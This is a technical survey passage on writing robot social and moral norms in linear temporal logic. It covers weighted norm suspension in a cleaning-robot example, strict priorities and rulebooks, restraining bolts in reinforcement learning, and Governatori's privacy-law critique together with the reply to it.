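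Bicchieri's account supports building at least some exceptions into the norm, because she takes social norms to apply to particular classes of situations from the start. For example, a norm of returning favours may not apply if the gift was a bribe. Similarly, people probably have no norm against interrupting someone to shout "fire".

The list of exceptions has no clear end. The person may have asked the robot to remind them of a meeting at three, even if they are on the phone. They may be on hold, singing, or reading aloud to a child who has just asked the robot a question. Every exception needs its own proposition, and the robot must be able to tell when it is true. Malle and colleagues suggest that people combine many features into an overall estimate of which context they are in, and find it implausible that people store a norm's context as a long conjunction of conditions. Similarly,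 a robot could use a separate program to estimate whether an interruption is acceptable and pass the result to the formula as one proposition. The formula would then be short and easy to check, but most of the norm would be in that program.

### Variation between groups

Under Bicchieri's definition, the same rule can be a social norm in one population and not in another. A population can be as small as a hospital unit. Porfirio and colleagues cite a study of a hospital delivery robot that tried to get people's attention. Staff found it disruptive in a unit where interruptions were unwelcome but friendly in a unit where people were easier to interrupt, so one fixed formula could not have suited both units.

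If the robot knows where it is, its designer can give it a different norm for each place. Sometimes a sign indicates which norm applies. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) discusses a robot that enters a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door. The robot may navigate perfectly and still violate people's expectations of privacy. The paper proposes treating the sign as part of the state of the world, which in LTL would only require adding a proposition for it.

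Written norms can also help robots that plan with language models. In *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*, Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of the people and objects around the robot and a set of social norms in first-order logic. They report that the robot reached its goal more often and violated fewer norms, especially in crowds. Their norms concern moving among people rather than talking to them.

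A robot that relies on a language model for social behavior may have learned common customs, which can hide a failure to take account of local ones. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, can detect this failure. It takes 11 episodes in which a model may succeed by following the house rules, reverses the relevant rules and changes the scoring to match. A model that only followed custom would pass the original episode and fail the reversed one. A planner that works from LTL formulas has no built-in customs, so it follows a reversed rule just as it would the original, even if somebody reversed the rule by mistake.

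Most households never write their rules down, so a robot may have to recognise them from what it sees. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether robots follow such unstated norms, and avoiding interruption is one of its eleven types of task. It gives the robot's planner either no hint, the general category of the norm or the specific rule. Comparing the three conditions can show whether a robot fails because it does not notice that a norm applies or because it cannot act on a norm it has been told. An LTL planner is always in the third condition, because someone has to give it the rule as a formula.

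The formula for a norm like N4 is difficult to learn by watching people. Bicchieri points out that when a group prohibits something, an observer usually sees nobody do it, which could have many explanations. A robot in a quiet office cannot tell whether people are waiting for each other to finish or have little to say. In *NormGym* (2026), agents have to work out a group's norm by moving among its members. They receive a mark whenever they violate it, and at each step they state their best guess and how confident they are. The marks give an agent information that it could not get from watching a group that always complies, but the agent has to break the norm to receive them. A few such violations may be acceptable for a rule about interrupting.

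## When the norms conflict: weights, priorities and suspended norms

When someone on the phone is about to walk into broken glass, a robot can either keep quiet and risk breaking N3 or speak up and break N4. Joining the norms with "and" does not help it choose, because the human's messes make the probability of satisfying the conjunction zero under every policy. By this measure, a robot that clears away the glass and breaks one norm for one step ranks no higher than one that pushes the glass into the hallway.

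In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, a follow-up to their paper on the cleaning robot, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) call every case of this sort a norm conflict, so even N1 alone counts as one. As in the first paper, they let the robot ignore a norm for a step in exchange for a penalty.

### Suspending a norm for one step

The method has five parts:

1. The planner translates each norm into an automaton of its own, instead of using one automaton for the whole conjunction.
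2. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses "keep" or "suspend" for each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened.
3. Suspending a norm of weight w at step t costs 0.99ᵗ × w. The sum of these costs over all norms and all steps is the *violation cost*.
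4. The planner forms the product of the MDP with all the automata at once.
5. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost, among those that satisfy every automaton's rule once the suspended steps are left out.

In the follow-up paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz define the same cost without automata. It is the minimum cost of deleting steps from the trace so that the formula is true of what remains. Suppose the rooms are dirty at steps 1 and 2 and clean at every other step. Deleting those two steps makes G roomsClean true, so with a weight of 1 the violation cost is 0.99 + 0.99² = 1.9701.

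For a norm with a deadline, this amounts to a penalty for lateness. The formula G(¬clean → F≤2 clean) allows two dirty steps in a row, so a mess that lasts five steps requires three deletions. Deleting the last three steps gives the lowest total penalty, because later steps carry smaller penalties. The robot can't know at the start how long the mess will last, so at each new step it reconsiders its earlier choices to keep or suspend the norm and takes the combination that now seems to have the lowest penalty. Suspension has no effect on a formula like GF clean, though, because no finite delay violates it.

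To find the cheapest policy, the planner uses *value iteration*. It starts with a rough estimate V(s) of the future cost from each state s of the product, and then repeatedly replaces every estimate with a better one:

V(s) ← the minimum, over the available actions, of the expected value of (cost of this step's suspensions + 0.99 × V(next state))

Suppose a piece of glass would damage the robot but cannot hurt anyone, and there is no other mess. Vacuuming it up brings a penalty of 200 and no later penalties. Leaving it brings a penalty of 1 now plus 0.99 times the estimated total penalty for the same situation one step later. If the first estimate is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.99 and 2.9701, and they approach 100 without reaching it. Because leaving the glass always has a lower estimated penalty than 200, the robot never vacuums it up.

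In some states, the robot can no longer satisfy the automata's rules, however many steps it suspends. The planner gives these states the penalty for suspending every norm forever.

### The four tests

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the duty a weight of 1, the safety norm 200, the moral norm 40,000 and the social norm 5. They ran four tests, adding one norm each time. The robot always starts in Room 1 and the human in Room 2.

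The first test is ordinary cleaning, with N1 as the only norm. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks, because recharging suspends N1 for less time than running out of power, which would suspend it for good.

In the second test, the robot also has N2, and there is a puddle in Room 1 that takes three steps to evaporate. Vacuuming it would reduce the robot's health by two units per step. The third test adds N3 and replaces the puddle with broken glass, which stays where it is and injures the human each time they enter the room. The robot cannot warn the human. In the fourth test, the robot has all four norms and can give a warning, but the human is on the phone in the other room. The human makes no new messes in this test and does not move during the call, which continues at each step with probability 0.8.

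| Test | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Waits for it to evaporate | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97 | Vacuums for one step | 200 |
| Broken glass | Vacuums it up at once | 200 | Leaves it for one step | at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| Phone call | Warns the human, then leaves the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96 | Vacuums it up | 200 |

While it waits for the puddle to dry, the robot cleans up any messes in Room 2. In the third test, the figure of 5,001 covers a single step of delay. If the robot left the glass there permanently, the human would keep walking into it, and the expected cost would be about 260,000.

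The robot behaves a little strangely in the last test. It interrupts the call to warn the human, then leaves the glass on the floor forever, because the penalty is 100 for a permanently dirty room and 200 for one step of damage. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 200, the warning would bring the total to about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. The labels "duty" and "safety norm" give no reason why such a small change in the discount factor should decide between them.

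Kasenberg and Scheutz fairly describe the tests as a proof of concept. They built four small cases and checked that the robot's choices looked reasonable, but did not compare the method with another planner or with people's judgements about the same cases.

The tests also leave much of the method unused. When a norm has the form "always p", the best choice is to suspend it at exactly the steps where p is false, so its automaton never needs to store information about past steps. N1, N2 and N3 all have this form, and N4 behaves the same way here because the phone call eventually ends. An ordinary MDP with a penalty of 1 for each dirty step, 200 for each step of damage and so on would have produced the same behaviour. The automata matter for norms that depend on the past, such as keeping a promise, but none of the four tests includes such a norm.

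### What the weights imply

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, suspending a norm at every step forever adds up to a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 times the norm's weight. The weights and the discount together determine how the norms trade off against each other, including in situations nobody tested.

| Norm | One step, now | Every step, forever | A single later violation counts for less than one dirty step now if it is more than |
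|---|---|---|---|
| N1, duty | 1 | 100 | – |
| N4, social | 5 | 500 | 160 steps away |
| N2, safety | 200 | 20,000 | 527 steps away |
| N3, moral | 40,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,054 steps away |

The robot would neglect its duty forever to avoid one step of damage, because the total penalty for the neglect is 100 and the penalty for the damage is 200. An owner who bought the robot to clean may disagree, especially if the damage is a scratch. Interrupting people forever has a total penalty of 500, so the robot would interrupt someone for up to 50 steps to avoid one step of damage, but would accept the damage if the alternative were 51 steps of interrupting.

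The moral norm outweighs the others as long as the injury is certain and immediate. If the robot broke N1, N2 and N4 at every step forever, the total penalty would be 20,600, about half the penalty for one injury now. This ranking also depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, the total would be 41,200, and the robot would allow one certain injury to avoid breaking those three norms forever.

The moral norm is outweighed much more easily when injury is a risk rather than a certainty. A probability p of injuring someone carries an expected penalty of 40,000p, which is less than 200 whenever p is below 0.005. The robot therefore accepts a risk of injury of up to 1 in 200 to avoid certain damage to itself, and up to 1 in 40,000 to avoid one dirty step. If it took the latter risk at every step, it would have about a 92% chance of injuring someone within 100,000 steps.

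Delay weakens the moral norm too. An injury t steps away counts as 40,000 × 0.99ᵗ, which falls below 200 once t is greater than 527. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not say how long a step lasts. If it were a second, the robot would treat an injury that was certain to happen in nine minutes as less serious than damage to itself now. It could still prevent the injury later if it had the chance, because the injury counts for more as it gets closer. The problem arises when the robot has to act early. For example, its only chance to pick up a shard may come before someone lays a rug over it, and picking it up would damage the robot.

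In the broken-glass test, the robot would still vacuum up the glass if N3, the moral norm, weighed far less than 40,000. A weight of 31 would be enough, which is less than a sixth of the safety norm's weight. The glass injures the human repeatedly if the robot never removes it, and the discounted number of injuries is about 6.5. The total penalty would then be about 100 + 6.5 × 31 = 301. Vacuuming up the glass brings a penalty of 200, plus less than 100 for later messes.

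### Wrongs on a single scale

Many people would object to setting a number for how much damage to a vacuum cleaner is worth a cut foot. A designer can reply that refusing to choose a number does not avoid the trade-off. Any robot that leaves its dock puts the people around it at some risk, and how far it goes to reduce that risk implies an exchange rate, even if nobody wrote it down. Explicit weights at least let other people inspect the rate and argue about it.

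This reply shows that a robot's choices in one situation fit some exchange rate, but not that a single rate fits every situation. Someone might accept a small risk of being hurt by their own robot in return for clean floors, and reasonably object to the same risk from a neighbour's robot. N3 has the same weight in both cases. A designer could write separate norms for the owner and for visitors, but each distinction needs another proposition and another weight.

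The violation cost also measures only how long a violation lasts. In the follow-up paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz call this their critical assumption and concede that it is probably false of real moral norms. A step in which someone gets a paper cut has the same violation cost, 40,000, as a step in which someone breaks a leg. If N3 is one norm for everybody, the violation cost is still 40,000 when two people are injured in the same step, because the robot suspends the norm only once. With a separate norm for each person it would be 80,000, which seems right. Full compliance requires the same thing whether the norm is written as one conjunction or as several formulas, but the choice can double the violation cost of an accident.

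Discounting is harder to defend, because an injury next week hurts as much as one today. The MDP already assigns probabilities to what may happen, so discounting because predictions about next week are less reliable would count the uncertainty twice. If the robot had a 1% chance of being scrapped at each step, the factor of 0.99 would be the probability that it survives each step. That would justify discounting its future cleaning, but not injuries from glass it leaves behind, because the glass will still be there when the robot is gone.

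### Strict priorities

The main alternative to weighing norms is to rank them. Under a *lexicographic* order, the planner first finds the policies that do best on the most important norm, then picks from those the ones that do best on the second, and so on down the list. If avoiding injury ranks above avoiding rudeness and dirt, no amount of rudeness or dirt can outweigh an injury, whatever the discount factor.

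Kasenberg and Scheutz originally proposed that the agent rank classes of norms strictly and use weights only within a class. Their example has no classes, so the agent weighs all four norms on one scale. They leave lexicographic orders to future work.

Strict priority works badly when actions carry risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car has some chance of a collision whenever it leaves the garage and none if it stays, so it never leaves. The cleaning robot would likewise stay still if it ranked N3 first and moving could trip someone.

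One way to resolve conflicts between norms is to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Rulebooks*, which researchers developed for automated vehicles, are sets of rules with a priority relation. One rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or two rules can be incomparable. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. It compares policies by their excess risk on each rule, which is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it has more excess risk, it has less on some higher-ranking rule.

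For a car merging onto a highway, avoiding a collision ranks above keeping a three-second distance, and the distances in front and behind can have equal rank. If the threshold for collisions is 1 in 100,000, the car can leave its garage if some driving policy meets that limit. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm goes through the rules in order of rank, discards policies that cannot be optimal, and bounds how far its answer is from the best one. It doesn't need a formula for the risks, but it requires a way to estimate them for any given policy and a limit on how quickly they can change between similar policies.

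Below the threshold, the planner treats all risks as equal, so it would raise the chance of a collision from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 200,000 for a slightly more comfortable ride. If no policy meets the threshold, the planner minimises the risk of collision before anything else, so the car again stays at home.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier agent by Neufeld that learns the reward and number of violations to expect from each action, and chooses between actions by a strict order with a threshold. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a strict order with norms that a robot can violate to varying degrees.

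Weights can also stand in for ranks. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster that if a best solution exists under a strict order, one can find it with weights 1, b, b², b³ and so on, provided that b is large enough. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) similarly substitutes a single score with an adjustable parameter for the strict order, in rulebooks where every rule has its own rank. A strict order therefore determines which rules need larger weights, but not how large the weights must be.

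### Restraining bolts

Agents that learn by trial and error need the priorities among their norms expressed as numbers. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019, naming it after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. A restraining bolt is a list of formulas in a version of LTL for finite traces, each with a reward that the agent receives in addition to its ordinary rewards. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, the agent does not need to know the transition probabilities of its world.

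*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that rewards for compliance can backfire. The merchant in the paper's forest game must not cut wood. Every step with no tree around counts as compliance and earns a reward r, so the merchant can collect more by making the journey longer. In a small example, no value of r works, because r must be more than about 103 to make leaving the wood alone worth more than taking it, but less than about 60 to make going to market worth more than loitering among the bandits until the game ends.

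They therefore reversed the method, so that each formula in a *normative restraining bolt* describes a violation, such as F(at_tree ∧ extract), and carries a penalty. An agent gains nothing by stalling when the norm does not currently apply to it. After a violation the automaton resets, so the agent still has a reason to avoid the next one. In one test the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked anyway, give up its goods. With hand-picked penalties of 5 and 120, it gave up its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second.

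A year later, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculated the penalties instead of guessing them. The designer supplies a strict order of norms. The algorithm computes every policy that would be best under some set of penalties, picks the one that fits the order, and finds the smallest penalties that make it the best. They prove that an agent with these penalties learns to respect the order. For the two norms about bandits, the smallest penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the hand-picked ones.

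In another test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The second norm alone keeps the merchant near home. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided the next, although the goods were better there. The higher-priority norm had the smaller penalty: 15.5 for missing the sunset, against 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. This is probably because the merchant earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, whereas the penalty for danger has to outweigh the better goods. Penalties in such a system depend on how tempting it is to break a norm as well as on the norm's importance, so a reader could not infer the ranking from them.

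Neufeld and colleagues (2026) drop the strict order and search for penalties by trial. They score each trained agent on its ordinary reward and its compliance with each norm, multiplying compliance by a power of b that depends on the norm's rank. A very large b makes the scoring approach a strict order. They chose b = 10 so that a large improvement on a minor norm can make up for a slight loss on a major one.

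They tested this in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player can sometimes eat the ghosts that pursue it. One norm prohibited eating ghosts. A norm of higher priority required the player to eat one before its score reached 100. The best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost, early. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN:

| Agent | Reached 100 points without eating a ghost | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
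|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| PPO, both norms | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| DQN, no norms | 65% | 3.71 | 84% |
| DQN, both norms | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |

PPO learned the compromise and still won nearly as often as before. DQN mostly obeyed the less important norm, and it played so badly that it must have finished about half of its games without reaching 100 points. Agents that learned from images of the game could follow some norms on their own but did not handle the conflict.

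Neufeld and colleagues also examined how b affects the outcome in a version of the game that allowed the player to eat blue ghosts. A larger b led to slightly better compliance with the more important norm and much worse compliance with the other. This supports their case against strict orders, but the designer still has to choose b, and so decide how much compliance with one norm to give up for another.

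### Learning the weights from behaviour

A robot could infer the weights by watching how someone acts when norms conflict, instead of asking a designer for them. Kasenberg and Scheutz developed an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the best behaviour under them resembles the observed behaviour as closely as possible.

They tested it on a grid of three by three cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. One norm requires it to be in the top-left cell at every step, and the other requires it to stay out of the cell in between. Each move goes in the wrong direction 20% of the time, so passing near the bad cell is risky. What the agent should do depends on how many times heavier the second norm is than the first:

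| Weight of "avoid the bad cell" relative to "be in the good cell" | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| less than 1.82 | Go straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Go around it through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Go around it along the far side |
| more than 14 | Give up on the good cell |

For each of these ranges, they generated ten short demonstrations with their own planner. They also gave the learner two false norms, the opposites of the real ones. The learner found the right range every time. In the first three cases, it gave the false norms little or no weight and reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, it made mistakes in some cells.

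The learner did not recover the weights themselves. In the first case the two norms had equal weights of 0.5, and it estimated 0.668 and 0.332. It could hardly have done better, because every ratio below 1.82 leads to the same behaviour. A robot that watched someone clear away broken glass would have the same problem, because the person's choice is equally consistent with a weight of 31 for N3 and a weight of 40,000. The difference would appear only in a new conflict, such as one with a small risk of injury, where the robot would have to guess. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could invent dilemmas and ask people what to do, which would narrow the range.

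Neufeld and colleagues point out that it is hard to collect enough demonstrations from real people and to make sure that they show ethical or legal behaviour. A person who leaves glass on the floor because they are in a hurry would teach the robot that injuries matter little.

### The cost of more norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of norms. If each norm's automaton has only two states, n norms multiply the number of world states by 2ⁿ, and the choice to keep or suspend each norm multiplies the number of actions by 2ⁿ. Both factors are 16 with four norms and over a million with twenty. The algorithm that learns weights has the same problem, and Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this makes it impractical for real systems. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Scheutz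 and Little, describes the methods as "only feasible in small domains".

Some of this growth is avoidable. A norm of the form "always p" can become a penalty on the states where p is false, so the product needs automata only for norms that depend on the past. But norms about promises, deadlines and repairs all depend on the past, and a household robot would need many of them.

Restraining bolts use the same product of automata, and computing the penalties from a strict order adds more computation. For the two norms about the market and the dangerous areas, computing them took about two and a half hours and required a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

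The Pac-Man agents are trained without listing the states of the product. A neural network receives the current state of each automaton as part of its input, so the input grows with the sum of the automata's sizes instead of their product. Twenty automata with two states each would add 40 inputs. But this method loses the guarantee that the agent will respect a given order, and it requires training many agents to find good penalties. Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of norms, averaged five agents in each trial, and report that one long training run takes about five hours on a single processor core. They expect the search to cope with larger sets of norms, but they tested no set with more than three.

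Scheutz and Little avoid weights. Their agent watches others perform a task, such as shopping in a simulated supermarket. If everyone it has seen in a given state took the same action, it treats that action as obligatory. If they took different actions, it treats each of those as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden. This leaves the agent far fewer choices to learn about, and it committed no violations while learning. The method assumes that actions always succeed and that all the demonstrators follow the same norms. It also doesn't record how much each norm mattered to the demonstrators, so the agent would have no basis for weighing norms in a conflict that none of them had faced.

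## Obligation left implicit in the formula

Scheutz and Little's agent sorts actions into obligatory, permitted and forbidden ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner has no such categories. It has only a list of formulas and a convention:

- A formula is obligatory if and only if it is on the list.
- The machine complies with a listed formula if and only if the formula is true of its trace.

The first part applies to the formulas exactly as listed. Any trace that satisfies G clean also satisfies F clean, but if the list contains only G clean, the robot has one obligation and incurs one penalty for a dirty step.

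LTL has no way to refer to the list of norms. A formula can make a requirement depend on facts, such as whether someone is talking, but not on whether another norm is in force. This is not a problem for the cleaning robot, whose four norms don't refer to each other, but laws often refer to other laws.

### What the convention makes possible

Complying with a norm just means making a formula true, so any program that handles LTL formulas can handle norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz could take their planning method from work on robot motion, and Porfirio and colleagues could use an ordinary model checker, without adding a theory of obligation to either.

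A designer can also test a list for contradictions before building anything, by having a program search for a trace that satisfies every formula. A list with both GF docked and G ¬docked fails because no trace satisfies both. The test is easy to pass, though. G roomsClean passes because it holds on a trace where the human never makes a mess.

Agents that learn from rewards benefit less directly. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) cites results showing that there is no general way to translate LTL formulas into rewards that ignore the past. Rewards of this kind failed in Arnold and colleagues' corridor.

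### Norms, goals and predictions

G roomsClean could be a norm for the robot, a goal that the robot has adopted, or a prediction that the rooms will always be clean. Suppose someone then finds dirt on the floor. If the formula was a prediction, it was wrong, and whoever made it should withdraw it. If it was a goal, the robot may give it up. If it was a norm, the robot has violated it, but the norm remains valid.

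According to Governatori, the main difference between norms and other constraints is that violating a norm does not produce an inconsistency. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) reports a related argument against reading G p as "p is obligatory". G p entails that p is true now, so it contradicts the facts if p is false. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could conclude after one violation that it may do anything.

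The argument works against a program that stores its norms among its beliefs about the world. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner keeps norms separate from beliefs and only checks whether each formula is true of the trace, so a violated norm is a false formula from which the planner infers nothing. But a planner that only maximises the probability of compliance has a practical version of the same problem, since after one injury it has no reason to prevent a second.

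N4 shows how a norm can unintentionally include a prediction. Its strong until adds GF ¬talking(h), which is a reasonable assumption about people on the phone but makes no sense as a requirement on the robot. The formula is the same whether it is an assumption or a requirement, so a reader needs the designer's notes to tell which was meant.

The convention does not separate obligations from prohibitions either. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) agrees with Hashmi that this distinction is "not fundamental", but keeps the two classes because they seemed more natural. It classes "Don't empty the apple orchard" as a prohibition and "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" as an obligation.

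### Adopting norms at run time

Because the norms are a separate list, a machine can in principle receive new ones while it is running. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, give the example of a rescue robot that joins different teams in different emergencies. Its own program makes it search a building room by room. One team also expects every robot to report that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another, so that nobody searches the same room twice. In simplified form, the norm is:

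G(surveyed → (¬leave W report))

The robot's designers could not have built this in, because the next team may have other rules. Giving the robot a new goal or rule of behaviour would not be enough either. A robot with the goal of informing the others might do so an hour later. If it instead had a rule to send a message after each survey, its existing rule for moving on might take effect first.

Their solution is to rewrite each norm as conditions on single steps. The rewriting adds a proposition *w*, for "waiting", which records that the robot still owes a report:

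- If the robot has surveyed the room, it does not leave now, and either it reports or *w* is true.
- If *w* is true, then at the next step the robot does not leave, and either it reports or *w* is still true.

In the later version of the method, which van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, describe, the robot then chooses each action as follows:

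1. If its own program offers an action that keeps all the norms, it takes such an action.
2. Otherwise, it takes any other available action that keeps them. It can always choose *wait*, which changes nothing in the world but lets *w* change.
3. If no action keeps all the norms, it performs *stop*, which changes nothing at all.

An agent is *weakly compliant* if every step it takes other than *stop* keeps the norms. The method guarantees this for every agent and every list, but only because an agent that cannot otherwise keep the norms may stop. A *strongly compliant* agent keeps the norms at every step of an infinite trace and never has to stop.

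Suppose a care robot must leave a patient's room as soon as the family comes in, and must hold a device as soon as the physician asks. If the family comes in just as the physician asks, the robot cannot do both. If it stops, it remains weakly compliant, but it neither leaves nor holds the device, and the family and the physician would each say that it broke its norm. Both norms are also violated in LTL, because their formulas are false of the trace. Stopping is harmless only when all the norms are prohibitions, such as a norm against interrupting people, which a stopped robot will not break.

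Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. In such a state, however the agent continues, a norm requires an action it cannot perform, one norm requires what another forbids, or the norms require two actions at the same time. They also prove that, if agents perform one action at a time, a list of norms is satisfiable exactly when some agent in some world could strongly comply with it. That agent or world may not be the one the designer has in mind. The care robot's two norms are satisfiable because on some traces the family never comes in just as the physician asks for help.

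Some lists are safe for any agent with the right abilities:

- A list that contains only norms of the form "if φ, do not do a next" is safe because the agent can always wait.
- A list that contains only norms of the form "if φ, do a next" is safe if the agent can do a whenever φ is true, and if no two of the conditions can be true together. The care robot's norms fail the second requirement.
- A list that contains only norms of the form "if φ, do a before b" is safe because the agent can put off b forever.

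The guarantee can fail when the forms are mixed. A norm to leave when the family comes in may clash with a norm not to leave while the patient is eating. The method considers only the next step, so an agent can run into a conflict it could have avoided by acting differently earlier. It also excludes norms that require something to happen eventually, so the rescue robot could not adopt F docked.

### Governatori's privacy law

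Governatori argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms, however convenient its tools are. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. If someone collects it illegally but destroys it before accessing it, this excuses the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

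The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. The second section excuses the collection of personal information but does not make it permitted. The third section therefore still prohibited the company from collecting medical information, and nothing excuses that offence. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

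To write the Act in LTL, let A mean that the company collects personal information, B that it destroys this information unread, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. Governatori needs a formula for "permitted". Deontic logicians usually define it as "not forbidden". If "A is forbidden" is G ¬A, then "A is not forbidden" is ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A. His formulas, renamed here to avoid confusion with the robot's norms, are:

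| Rule | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | ¬C → (G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B)) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it makes amends |
| R2 | C → F A | With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted |
| R3 | G ¬A → G ¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
| R4 | F A → F D | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

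Governatori writes the right-hand side of R1 with a special operator, but it has the meaning given here. The company's behaviour is this run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and all later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, collects personal information | no | yes | no | no |
| B, destroys it unread | no | no | yes | no |
| C, has a court order | no | no | no | no |
| D, collects medical information | no | yes | no | no |

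All four formulas are true at step 0. R1 is true because the destruction at step 2 follows the collection at step 1. R2 is true because there is no court order. R3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes G ¬A false. R4 is true because the company collects both kinds. The same reasoning applies at step 1. The formulas are also true from step 2 onwards, because the company collects nothing from then on. Under the LTL version, the company therefore complied with the Act at every step, although it actually broke the law at step 1.

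R2 and R4 also turn permissions into duties, so lawful behaviour can make them false. R2 is false if a company obtains a court order and then decides not to collect anything. R4 is false if a company lawfully collects personal information but has no interest in anyone's health.

### The reply

Alechina and colleagues answer that the translation is at fault. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen", so F A is not a suitable formula for a permission, and its failure is not evidence against LTL in general. R3 has a similar fault. It applies when nobody collects personal information, rather than when collecting it is prohibited, so a company can escape the ban on collecting medical information by also breaking the ban on collecting personal information.

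One proposal is to leave out permission and describe which runs are lawful. Three formulas sort the runs into classes. Here, a run is *weakly compliant* if the company broke a norm and made amends, which is unrelated to the term's use for an agent that stops.

| Class | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) | At every step, the company has a court order or collects nothing |
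| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) | It collects personal information without an order at least once, always destroys it, and never collects medical information without an order |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) | At some step without an order, it collects medical information, or personal information that it never destroys |

They state without proof that every run belongs to exactly one class. The proof is short:

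- The third formula is false exactly when two conditions hold: G(¬C → ¬D), and G((¬C ∧ A) → F B). These are also the last two parts of the second formula.
- Take a run that meets both conditions. If F(¬C ∧ A) is true of it, the run is weakly compliant. If not, the company never collects personal information without an order. By the first condition it never collects medical information without one either, so the run is fully compliant.
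- A fully compliant run contains no collection without an order, so it meets both conditions and cannot be violating. It also makes F(¬C ∧ A) false, so it cannot be weakly compliant. A weakly compliant run meets both conditions too, so it cannot be violating.

Governatori's run falls into the third class, as it should, because D is true at step 1 and C is not.

The proof doesn't depend on what F B means, so any other formula could replace it in both lines. This is useful because F B, like GF clean, sets no deadline, and Alechina and colleagues point out that a real law would. They also suggest replacing B with a condition on the whole run, ¬read U destroyed, to make it explicit that nobody accesses the data before they are destroyed. With both changes, the excuse becomes (¬read U destroyed) ∧ F≤k destroyed, and a company that misses the deadline has visibly broken the law.

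### What remains open

The reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot separate lawful runs from unlawful ones, but Governatori's own claim is more careful. He grants that his example defeats only one translation, and that someone could write formulas to fit whichever of a system's paths break no norm. He calls such an analysis useless because people must first do the legal reasoning themselves, and because checking the system against formulas derived from its own paths will always succeed.

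The first reason applies here because the third section of the Act mentions what is *permitted*, and Alechina and colleagues had to work out for themselves that this means having a court order. The second reason does not apply, because they derived their formulas from the Act and not from any company's behaviour, so a check on a new company can fail.

This becomes a problem when the law changes. Suppose the legislature amends the first section so that the person's consent also makes collection lawful. The wording of the third section can stay the same, because "permitted" now also covers consent. But the three formulas contain only C, so someone has to find every place where C stood for a permission and change it. This is easy in a law with three sections. According to *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), only a handful of projects have tried to turn entire privacy laws into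 formulas paragraph by paragraph. One of them covered the operational requirements of two American laws, one on financial data and one on health data.

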